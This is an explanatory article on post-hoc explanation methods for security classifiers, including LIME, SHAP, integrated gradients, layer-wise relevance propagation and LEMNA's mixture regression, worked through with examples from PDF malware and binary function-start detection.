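# Post-hoc explanation methods for deep neural network classifiers in security

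## What it means to explain a security classifier's decision

A post-hoc explanation method is used to find which parts of an input led a trained machine-learning model to its decision, without changing the model. In computer security, the models are mostly classifiers, which sort files into malware and harmless software, or network traffic into attacks and ordinary use. Many are deep neural networks, which compute their output through several layers of weighted sums. They output a class and its probability, but no reasons for the decision.

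People who act on these outputs often need the reasons for them. Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, face hundreds or thousands of alerts. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) points out that explanations help them confirm that an alert is real, then repair the damage and block re-entry. Developers worry that the network may have learned only some quirk of its training files rather than something about malware. In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) introduced an explanation method designed for security and cited practitioners' distrust of opaque models as a reason deep learning had not spread further in the field.

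### From a file to a list of numbers

A neural network takes numbers as input, so someone has to decide how to represent a file as numbers. This representation is a feature vector, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, in which each entry is the value of one feature of the file.

The main example here is a classifier for malicious PDF documents. Smutz and Stavrou devised its 135 features by hand in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features* (2012). Their software runs text-matching patterns over the raw file to extract features such as the number of markers for fonts, pages or JavaScript (program code embedded in the document), the number of capital letters in the title, and the position of the first end-of-file marker. It makes little attempt to parse the document, since malicious PDFs are often malformed. Guo and colleagues used the same features but set every nonzero value to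 1, so that features with large values would not skew the training. Their classifier therefore receives 135 binary values, and the JavaScript entry is the same for a document with one script as for a document with fifty.

The vector also leaves out a good deal, some of it on purpose. Smutz and Stavrou avoided features tied to a particular vulnerability because they wanted to catch new attacks. They analyzed two malicious PDFs that exploit the same software flaw. One is a 4 MB file from a targeted email, with font definitions and a news text that the victim never sees. The other came through web traffic and is only 2 KB, 70% of which is an object labelled as "Creator" metadata, where the attacker hid the script. The two files have quite different structure and metadata, and neither vector contains the exploit itself. An explanation of the classifier's decision can therefore only point to entries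 of the vector. An analyst may learn that the presence of JavaScript counted heavily, but not which line of the script does the harm.

Newer feature sets are larger and work in much the same way. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) turns a Windows program into 2,568 numbers, including byte frequencies, header fields and matches for 76 text patterns. Only the first 696 numbers carry information for PDF, Android and Linux files. The paper's benchmark classifiers are boosted decision trees, but a neural network could use the same features. Intrusion detectors use properties of network traffic such as protocol type, packet length, connection duration and the number of connections.

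The order of elements matters in program code, so the vector is the sequence itself and each position is a feature. Guo and colleagues studied a network that finds where functions begin in a compiled program, an early step in reverse engineering, which recovers readable code from machine code. They cut the program into sequences of at most 200 bytes and converted each byte from hexadecimal to decimal, so 90 became 144.

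### From the numbers to a probability

For the PDF vectors Guo and colleagues used a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network. Each layer computes

$$h = \varphi(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the output of the layer before, $W$ a table of weights, $b$ a list of offsets and $\varphi$ a fixed nonlinear function, in this case one that squeezes each sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the final outputs match the known labels. The layers of the PDF network have 135, 100, 50, 10 and 2 units, and the last two units stand for the two classes. That makes 13,500 + 5,000 + 500 + 20 = 19,020 weights, a tiny network, and it classifies 98.64% of the test files correctly.

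Even in a network this small, nobody can tell from the weights why it made a decision. The JavaScript entry alone has 100 weights, one for each unit in the first hidden layer. The effect of each weight on the result depends on what the other 134 entries contribute to the same unit and on how three further layers combine the units' outputs.

A recurrent network handles sequences. It takes in one element at a time and carries a memory forward:

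$$h_t = \varphi(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b).$$

The state $h_t$ at position $t$ depends on the current element $x_t$ and, through the second weight table $U$, on everything before it. A bidirectional network adds a second pass from the end of the sequence to the beginning, so that each position has context from both sides. Shin, Song and Moazzezi (2015), in *Recognizing Functions in Binaries with Neural Networks*, used recurrent networks to find function starts, and Guo and colleagues rebuilt their design. The network outputs, for every byte, the probability that a function starts there. For the sequence 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c, the output is 0.99 at the byte 83 and 0.01 everywhere else. The decision to explain is the one at 83, and any byte in the sequence, including 83 itself, may be part of the explanation.

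### Relevance scores

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation in a way that most of this literature follows in substance. Let the target classifier $f$ be the trained network under study, and let $f(x) = y$ be its decision on the input $x$. An explanation is a vector $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_d)$, where $r_i$ is the relevance score of feature $i$. In the paper's convention, a positive score means the feature counted towards the decision, and a negative score means it counted against it. The analyst usually gets a short ranked list of features, or the input itself with the important parts in colour.

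For one malicious PDF, the top five features in Guo and colleagues' explanation were two kinds of JavaScript marker that the file contained and three metadata properties that it lacked. A feature's absence can also count as evidence. But a relevance vector only partly explains the decision, because it ranks the features without showing whether the JavaScript would have been enough by itself or mattered only because the metadata was missing.

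An explanation of this sort is local, meaning it concerns one decision on one input. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves over many inputs. *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in security by Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), connects global explanations with finding a model's biases and strengths. An analyst reviewing a single alert needs a local explanation. In the review's example, the alert is for a port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. The analyst can trust the alert if the explanation highlights many short connections with few successful logins, which are characteristic of a port scan.

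Feature selection is a different task from explaining a classifier's decisions. It is done before training, on the whole dataset, to drop features that the learning problem can do without. An experiment that Smutz and Stavrou ran to study evasion shows how much the two can differ. Their random forest, which takes the majority vote of many decision trees, misclassified about 0.12% of the files. When they replaced the font counts of the malicious files with values typical of benign ones, the error rose to 13.61%. When they instead deleted the font count from the data and trained a new forest, the error only went from 0.13% to 0.20%. The first forest depended heavily on a feature that the task hardly required. Feature selection could reasonably have discarded the font count, but an explanation of the first forest's decisions would have to include it.

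Another way to get reasons is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a small decision tree. The difficulty, according to Bhusal and colleagues, is that complex networks often outperform simpler models on raw data such as system logs. Some recent designs are meant to offer both readability and performance. *DeepWeave* (2026) describes an intrusion detector that combines a neural network with symbolic rules, so that the rule behind an alert also serves as its explanation. In one configuration, about three quarters of the alerts rested on rules that were sufficient by themselves. The rest used rules that combine a looser condition with evidence from the neural network, so part of the reason for those alerts is still a network's output. Post-hoc methods instead explain a network that somebody has already trained and does not want to replace.

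### Who can look inside the network

White-box methods use the network's weights or its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Black-box methods only send inputs to the classifier and read its outputs. LIME and SHAP, two widely used general-purpose methods, are black-box methods, as is LEMNA, by Guo and colleagues.

Which group of methods someone can use depends on their access to the model. Warnecke and colleagues point out that a detector's developer has all the parameters and can use either group, as can practitioners who share a trained model among themselves. A customer of a remote machine-learning service can only send queries. An auditor testing a proprietary product is normally limited to queries too, unless they are prepared to reverse-engineer the product and extract the model.

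Researchers disagree about whether security needs black-box methods. Guo and colleagues argue that it does, because people often use ready-made models without having all of the architecture, parameters and training data. But gradient methods need the weights and not the training data, so white-box analysis is still possible on a downloaded network with its weights intact. Warnecke and colleagues add that stand-alone detectors often compute predictions and explanations in the same system, where the network is accessible and a black-box method would leave available information unused. Guo and colleagues had a second reason, which was stronger in 2018: many white-box methods were designed for convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, and did not work on the perceptrons and recurrent networks common in security. However, some white-box methods work on all of these architectures, and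 Warnecke and colleagues compared only methods that do.

An outsider can have even less to work with than the term "black box" suggests. VirusTotal, for example, runs a submitted file through about 70 antivirus products. In the sample report that Joyce and colleagues print, each product's entry gives only the category "malicious" and the name of a threat, with no probability. A method that measures how a probability changes as features change would have only the label to use, and couldn't detect any effect that didn't flip it.

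### What makes security data difficult

Most explanation methods were developed for images, which make explanation easier in several ways. A program can darken a pixel slightly and measure a slight change in the output. Neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, and a person can see at once whether the highlighted region makes sense.

Each feature in the PDF vectors is 0 or 1, so even the smallest possible change is abrupt, such as turning a document with JavaScript into one without. There are $2^{135}$ possible vectors, roughly $4 \times 10^{40}$, and Guo and colleagues had 9,999 files for training and testing together. The network therefore had no examples of most of the vectors around any given file, and many of those vectors may correspond to no working document. The vectors are also sparse, meaning that many entries are zero. Guo and colleagues argue that sparsity makes the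 decision boundary, the surface that separates the two classes, less smooth and so harder to imitate with a simple model.

The two classes also differ in the evidence that supports them. Warnecke and colleagues observed that a few features are enough to make a sample malicious, whereas a great variety of features can make it benign. Removing the incriminating features from malware makes the classifier call it harmless, but a harmless program usually keeps its label when features are removed, because the decision does not depend on any particular one. A method that learns by switching features off and checking whether the decision changes may therefore find no change on benign inputs. The imbalance was severe for the two Android malware detectors in their study and much milder for PDFs. Benign PDFs have distinctive features of their own, such as font markers, which appear in 98.4% of them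 and in 20.8% of malicious PDFs.

In program code, a byte means little apart from its neighbours. One sequence that Guo and colleagues examined is 83 c4 1c c3 83 ec 1c, in which the byte 83 occurs twice. The first 83, followed by c4, adds to the stack pointer, which releases a function's working memory as the function finishes. The next instruction, c3, returns from the function. The second 83, followed by ec, subtracts from the stack pointer to reserve memory for a new function. The network correctly marks the second 83 as a function start, but a method that treats each byte as independent evidence has no natural way to express why the second 83 qualifies and the first does not.

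Errors in an explanation also do more harm here than in image classification. If the highlighted region of a photographed orange has ragged edges, as Guo and colleagues remark, the viewer still gets the idea, but one wrongly highlighted byte can badly mislead an analyst. If an explanation of the sequence above gives the top score to c3, the analyst will conclude that the network identifies a function start by the return instruction before it. If the top score goes to ec, the rule seems to be that functions start by reserving memory. Both rules are sensible, but they fail in different places, since compilers sometimes put a return in the middle of a function, so an analyst who infers the wrong rule will look for the network's mistakes in the wrong code.

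## Attributing a decision with a linear model or with gradients

LIME and SHAP, the black-box methods in common use by 2018, alter the input many times, record how the classifier's output changes, and fit a linear model to the results. White-box methods compute their scores from the network itself. Both kinds usually compare the input, explicitly or implicitly, with another input in which features are missing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between methods to how this comparison is set up.

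### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is based on the idea that a classifier may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still be simple near one input (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). For a PDF that the classifier labels as malicious, LIME works as follows.

1. Take the document's feature vector $x$ and set a random selection of its nonzero features to zero. This gives a perturbed sample. A binary vector $z$ records the selection: $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ kept its value and $z_i = 0$ if it was switched off. Repeat a few thousand times.
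2. Send each perturbed sample to the target classifier and record the probability of "malicious".
3. Give each perturbed sample a weight, which is larger the closer the sample is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model $g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i$ to the recorded probabilities, so that errors on heavily weighted samples cost more.
5. Read the coefficients $\beta_i$ as relevance scores.

The linear model is the surrogate model, and LIME chooses it by solving

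$$\arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $x_z$ is the perturbed sample for $z$, and $G$ is the set of linear models. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the sample and the original, and the width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit the surrogate to at most $K$ nonzero coefficients, because hundreds would be too many for a person to understand. Solving that problem exactly is intractable, so they first pick $K$ features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the model on those features alone.

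LIME's scores can reveal that an accurate classifier relies on irrelevant words. In an example from the LIME paper, a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

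The width $\sigma$ is hard to choose. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a slightly simplified form of LIME for tables of numbers, which divides each feature's range into bins and treats a feature as switched off when its new value falls outside the original value's bin. They proved that if the function under study is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to its partial derivatives, and features that the function does not use get a coefficient of zero. But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. For $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. When they changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature dropped out of the explanation and the first stayed. They also showed that the surrogate's prediction at the original input is generally wrong, and that taking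 more samples does not remove the error.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) then analyzed LIME's default software in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software weights each sample by $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features that changed. They give the default width as $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features. A sample in which every feature has changed therefore gets the weight $\exp(-2/3)$, about half that of the original, regardless of $d$, so LIME is only weakly local with these settings.

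A narrower width would make the fit more local, but then most samples would carry almost no weight, and the coefficients would depend on which samples happened to be drawn. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that the coefficients of the image version converge as the number of samples grows. The number of samples their theorem requires rises with $d^7$ and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the width. At that version's default width of 0.25, the second factor is $e^{64}$, while the software draws 1,000 samples. *GLIME* (2023) gives a similar bound with a factor of $2^{4d}$. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so LIME may well converge with far fewer samples, but the theory does not guarantee that it has converged at the default settings.

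### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players of a cooperative game. SHAP treats the features as the players and the classifier's output as the payoff.

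Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $d!$ orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So if the features join one at a time in random order, $\phi_i$ is the average change in output when feature $i$ joins.

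Lundberg and Lee showed that among scores that add up in this way, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the scores plus the output for the empty set equal $f(x)$. Second, a missing feature scores zero. Third, if the classifier changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every context, that feature's score does not fall.

The formula runs over every subset, which is hopeless for 135 PDF features. Lundberg and Lee found that a regression of LIME's type gives the same values, if one drops the penalty $\Omega$ and uses the weights

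$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The denominator is zero for the empty set and the full set, so their weights are infinite. The fitted model must therefore match the classifier exactly at these two points, so $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The software package *shapr* instead sets these weights to a large constant, such as one million (*shapr*, 2025).

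Why should a regression return Shapley values? Lundberg and Lee offer an intuition: the Shapley formula is a difference of means, and a mean is itself a least-squares estimate, so some set of weights ought to do it. A short calculation confirms that these are the right ones. The infinite weights already fix the sum of the coefficients. At the minimum the derivative of the squared error satisfies one equation per feature. Subtract the equation for feature $j$ from the one for feature $i$. The subsets that contain both features cancel, and what remains is

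$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr].$$

Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives the same expression. Two lists of numbers with the same sum and the same pairwise differences are identical.

The result predates SHAP, and *shapr* credits it to Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau (1988) as well as to Lundberg and Lee. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that the same type of regression can return other recognisable values if the weights are changed. In practice, people sample subsets instead of listing them all. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) stresses that this gives an approximation, because the equality is exact only for the full list.

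The weights are symmetric and do not depend on closeness to the original input, so a document with only one feature left counts as much as a document with one feature removed. With 135 features, the subsets of size one have a total weight of 1, and the subsets of size 67 have a total weight of about 0.03. The regression therefore relies most on samples that are almost intact or almost empty.

### Gradients and relevance propagation

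Someone who has the network's weights can do without sampling. The simplest white-box score is the plain gradient,

$$r_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient attribution can fail when the output saturates, meaning that it stops changing as a feature increases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a common building block of networks, returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the output even though it is the only feature.

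When a classifier is confident, the gradient of its output probability is small. If the network computes that probability with a sigmoid, the slope of the sigmoid at a probability of 0.99 is only $0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 0.01. This shrinks all the relevance scores by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. A saturated unit deeper in the network is a bigger problem because it can bring the scores of the features that act through it close to zero.

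Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gets round the problem by adding up gradients along a route. It starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of features, and moves in a straight line to $x$:

$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Between 20 and 300 points are usually enough to approximate it within 5%, and the user can check this by comparing the total of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$.

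Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also works backwards from the output but does not use derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of relevance to hand down from layer to layer without loss:

$$f(x) = \cdots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \cdots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

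The superscript is the layer, and the last sum runs over the input features. This conservation rule does not settle the scores by itself. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −1 to a linear output of 2. Sharing the output in proportion to the absolute sizes gives 1.5 and 0.5, which adds up to 2 but hides that the second feature counted against the decision. Sharing it in proportion to the signed contributions gives 3 and −1, which also adds up. Bach and colleagues prefer signed proportions. Unit $i$ receives from unit $k$ in the layer above the amount

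$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. The denominator can come close to zero and blow up the scores, so a common variant adds a small number $\epsilon$ to it. In networks built from ReLU units, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes, the result resembles the gradient multiplied by the input, with zero as an unstated baseline.

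Critics of LRP object that its scores depend on how a network arranges its computation. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that return the same output for every input but get different LRP scores, although their gradients are identical.

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and scores that feature by how much the output falls.

### Both features, or either one

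A function of two features can show how these methods differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ indicate whether a PDF contains each of two kinds of JavaScript marker. The baseline is zero for each, and the document contains both, so $x = (1,1)$. One classifier computes a logical AND, $f = x_1 x_2$, and flags a document only if both markers are present. Another computes a logical OR, $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, and flags a document if at least one is present. Both return 1 for this document and 0 for the baseline.

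AND can be written as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. At the input $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 1$. Occluding $x_1$ also gives $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1$. The Shapley value is 1/2, because adding $x_1$ changes the output by 0 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, and the two orderings are averaged. Integrated gradients gives $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$, since both features equal $\alpha$ on the straight line from baseline to input. In an unweighted linear fit to the four binary points, the slope for $x_1$ is the mean output with $x_1$ present minus the mean output with $x_1$ absent, which is $1/2 - 0 = 1/2$.

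For OR with both markers present, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2 = 0$. Occlusion also gives zero, because removing one marker leaves the other to keep the output unchanged. In each Shapley ordering, the marker added first receives all the credit and the second receives none, so each marker averages $1/2$. Integrated gradients also gives each marker $\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1/2$, and the linear fit gives $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$.

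| Method | AND: score of each feature | OR: score of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gradient and occlusion each make a single change to the original document. When two features interact, as in AND, each is necessary and gets full credit, so the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1. When the features are redundant, as in OR, neither is necessary and both score zero. In the second case, an analyst who relied on occlusion would conclude that JavaScript had nothing to do with the alarm, even though it was the only cause.

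The other three methods average over several contexts, so they still assign importance to the redundant features, but they give the same answer for both classifiers. This matters when assessing what it would take to evade the detector, because an attacker has to remove only one marker to evade the AND classifier but both to evade the OR classifier. In this small example, running occlusion alongside Shapley values would distinguish the two cases.

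LIME itself weights the four points, which puts its scores between those of the two groups. If each feature switched off halves a sample's weight, the fit gives each feature 2/3 for AND and 1/3 for OR. As the kernel width shrinks, these scores approach 1 and 0, the same as occlusion's. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) observes more generally that the choice of weights strongly affects how non-linear effects are shared among the features.

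LRP needs a network, not just a formula. On binary inputs, a single unit computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ behaves as AND, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ behaves as OR. If the constant −1 receives a proportional share of the relevance, the features score 1 each for AND and 0 each for OR. If only the features receive relevance, they score 1/2 each in both cases. Which half of the table LRP belongs in therefore depends on a convention about constants that few users would think to look up.

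The averaging methods agree partly because there are only two features. If the alarm needs $p$ features together, Shapley values and integrated gradients give each feature $1/p$. Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on a similar detector, which returns 1 only if all the pixels in a certain set are lit in an image of a digit. When the set was spread over $p$ patches of the image, LIME gave each patch about $1/2^{p-1}$, as their theory predicts. For ten features, that is roughly 0.002 each, compared with 0.1 for Shapley values. LIME's random samples rarely keep all ten features, so few of them trigger the alarm.

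Integrated gradients can also differ from Shapley values because it depends on the network's behavior between the binary points, where no real file lies. The functions $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ agree on all four binary inputs, so they have the same Shapley values. But for $x_1^2 x_2$, integrated gradients gives 2/3 to the first feature and 1/3 to the second, and the plain gradient gives 2 and 1. Two classifiers of binary PDF vectors can therefore receive different explanations even if their outputs are the same for every possible document.

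### What a baseline of zero means for a file or a flow

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that conveys no signal and gives a network output near zero. For photographs, they use a black image. Security data have no equally obvious baseline, although Warnecke and colleagues describe LIME and SHAP as setting entries to zero and name a vector of zeros as a possible baseline for integrated gradients.

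Zero is a natural baseline for some features. One of the two Android detectors that Warnecke and colleagues studied uses features such as the permissions an app requests, where zero means that the app does not request the permission. Zero is less clearly suitable for the PDF vectors, because a vector of 135 zeros describes a document with no pages, fonts or JavaScript. Nearly all benign PDFs contain font markers, so the classifier may well score this empty vector as suspicious. If it returned 0.7 for the empty vector and 0.99 for the file under study, Shapley values and integrated gradients would distribute only the difference of 0.29 among the features, leaving most of the file's score unexplained.

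With a zero baseline, these methods also can't attribute a decision to the absence of a feature. If a feature is already zero, occlusion changes nothing, integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i = 0$, and every difference in the Shapley formula is zero. In the PDF explanation from Guo and colleagues, three of the top five features were metadata properties that the file lacked. To give those properties a nonzero score, these methods would need a baseline that has them, such as a typical benign document. The plain gradient uses no baseline, so it can give an absent feature a nonzero score.

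A baseline of zero causes problems for network flows because zero is often a meaningful value. The short duration of a port scan's connections is close to zero, so integrated gradients assigns it almost no importance, even though it helps identify the attack. If the developer first rescales each feature to have a mean of zero, the baseline represents the average flow, and the same short duration can score highly. In program code, zero is the byte 00, which begins an addition instruction on the common x86 processors, so replacing a byte with zero inserts a different instruction rather than removing the byte.

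The alternative to a fixed value is to average over plausible ones, which requires deciding how to treat correlated features. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the features in $S$, so the missing features take values that occur in the data alongside those in $S$. Because this expectation is hard to estimate, they then assume that features are independent and fill in the missing ones without regard to the rest. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. Suppose two JavaScript markers always occur together and the network uses only the first. Filling in values independently gives the first marker all the credit. Under the original definition, the two share it equally, because observing either one reveals the other. If the purpose is to find out what the network uses, the simplified version is better here, although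 it queries the network on documents that never occur.

### The two assumptions that LEMNA's designers attacked

Guo and colleagues built LEMNA because they thought LIME and similar methods rested on two assumptions that security data violate.

LIME assumes that the decision boundary is approximately linear near the input and fits a straight line to it there. Guo and colleagues argue that in most complex networks the boundary is straight only in a very small region. Random samples easily fall outside that region, and a line fitted to them puts the boundary in the wrong place. In introducing LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues had acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring the fit on the perturbed samples and reporting it to the user.

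The default weights that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed strengthen the criticism, because they let distant samples influence the fit so much. But while poor fit is a serious objection to a method meant to reproduce the classifier near the input, it is a weaker one to a method meant only to average the effects of features. In the AND example, the unweighted linear fit is off by 1/4 at all four points, which makes it useless as a stand-in for the classifier, yet its coefficients are still the exact average effect of each feature. Shapley values are also well defined for any classifier, however irregular its boundary.

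The second assumption is that features are independent, both in the data and in their effect on the classifier's output. Tabular LIME draws each feature separately, and Garreau and von Luxburg confirm that even strong correlations in the training set do not carry over to the samples. For an Android app, this can produce a program that calls a protected function without requesting the permission for it. The linear surrogate also has one coefficient per feature and none for combinations of features, so it cannot account for the two 83 bytes in the function-start example. More realistic samples would solve only the first problem.

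Guo and colleagues were concerned mainly with the classifier, and with recurrent networks in particular. Giving the surrogate a coefficient for every pair of features would add 19,900 coefficients for a sequence of 200 bytes. They kept to linear models and fitted several at once.

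## Mixture regression: several linear models fitted together

Mixture models describe data from several groups when nobody recorded which observation belongs to which group. Marin, Mengersen and Robert (2005), in *Bayesian Modelling and Inference on Mixtures of Distributions*, give an example from 1887. The distribution of conscripts' heights in central France had two peaks, and Bertillon explained that some of the young men came from the plains and others from the mountains. In mixture regression, each group has its own linear relation between input and output, and fitting the model means estimating the relations and the groups together.

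LEMNA and DMM-MEN both use mixture regression. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested DMM-MEN on image classifiers in *Explaining Deep Learning Models*. Both methods fit the mixture to inputs paired with the target classifier's outputs, in the hope that each group will cover a part of the input space where the classifier behaves almost linearly.

### The model

Both methods assume that

$$y_i \sim \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, N(\beta_k x_i,\ \sigma_k^2).$$

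Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th sample, $y_i$ is the classifier's output for it, and $K$ is the number of mixture components. Component $k$ is a linear model whose vector $\beta_k$ holds one coefficient per feature, so $\beta_k x_i$ is its prediction. $N(m, s^2)$ is the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, so $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the component's outputs around that prediction. The weight $\pi_k$ is the share of samples in component $k$. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and are the same for every input. Adding a feature that always equals 1 gives each component an intercept.

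The formula describes picking a component with probability $\pi_k$ and then drawing $y_i$ from the normal distribution around that component's prediction. A trained classifier always returns the same output for the same input, so the randomness in the formula represents ignorance about which linear model applies.

LEMNA uses six mixture components in its main experiments, while DMM-MEN allows infinitely many in principle but caps the number in practice. DMM-MEN also converts probabilities to log-odds before fitting, because a linear function can give values outside the range from 0 to 1. The methods otherwise differ mostly in how they restrict the coefficients. LEMNA ties the coefficients of neighbouring features together, while DMM-MEN puts Bayesian priors on them.

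Guo and colleagues also write LEMNA's model as $y = \sum_k \pi_k(\beta_k x + \epsilon_k)$, where $\epsilon_k$ is noise. Taken literally, this is a different model that averages the components' predictions instead of choosing one, so it is equivalent to a single linear regression with coefficients $\sum_k \pi_k\beta_k$. LEMNA's fitting procedure relies on the mixture of normal distributions.

### Assigning samples to components

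Once the parameters have values, Bayes' rule gives the probability that sample $i$ belongs to component $k$:

$$\hat z_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, N(y_i \mid \beta_k x_i, \sigma_k^2)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, N(y_i \mid \beta_j x_i, \sigma_j^2)},$$

where $N(y \mid m, s^2)$ is the height of the normal curve at $y$. A component gets a high probability if its prediction comes close to the actual output. LEMNA alternates between computing these probabilities and refitting each linear model to its samples, until the assignments settle. DMM-MEN draws the assignments at random as part of a Bayesian simulation. Either way $y_i$ appears in the formula, so nobody can assign a sample before querying the classifier.

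LEMNA explains a decision by taking the component that best approximates the classifier near the input and ranking the features by that component's coefficients. DMM-MEN does much the same. *A Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Approach to Mixture of Regression* (2021) describes this ability to infer coefficients for each data point as the main attraction of mixture regression.

Guo, Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that one component is enough near the explained input. They concede that this fails in some cases and suggest combining the coefficients of several components in those cases. In the published NIPS reviews of *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (2018), one referee expected that explaining a single prediction might take many components, so using only one could make the prediction uninterpretable. The referee still considered the assumption "quite strong" after reading the reply,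 but supported the paper.

### Two lines for an absolute value

Suppose a classifier has one feature and its output is $y = |x|$, with samples spread symmetrically around zero. The best single line has slope 0, because the rise on the right cancels the fall on the left. An explanation based on that line would give the feature a score of zero, although the output changes with $x$ everywhere except at $x = 0$.

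A mixture of two components, with slopes +1 and −1, does better. Each has weight 1/2 because it fits half of the samples exactly. At $x = 2$ the output is 2, and the components predict 2 and −2. The component with slope +1 fits, so the feature's relevance score is +1. At $x = -2$ the other component fits, so the score is −1. Both scores equal the true local slope.

The choice of component becomes uncertain near the corner. With $\sigma_k = 0.1$ for both components, the probability of the correct one is 0.88 at $x = 0.1$ but only 0.505 at $x = 0.01$, where an explanation is almost as likely to give the opposite score as the correct one.

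With binary features, the assignment of documents to components may not be unique. The AND classifier from earlier flags a PDF only if it contains both JavaScript markers. A linear model with an intercept can match any three of the four possible documents exactly, which leaves one for a second component. If the document left out has neither marker, the larger component is $y = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and both markers score 1. If it has only the first marker, the larger component is $y = x_1$, so the first marker scores 1 and the second scores 0. Leaving out the document with only the second marker reverses those scores. All these mixtures fit the data perfectly, so the explanation depends on the restrictions on the coefficients or on the starting values of the fit.

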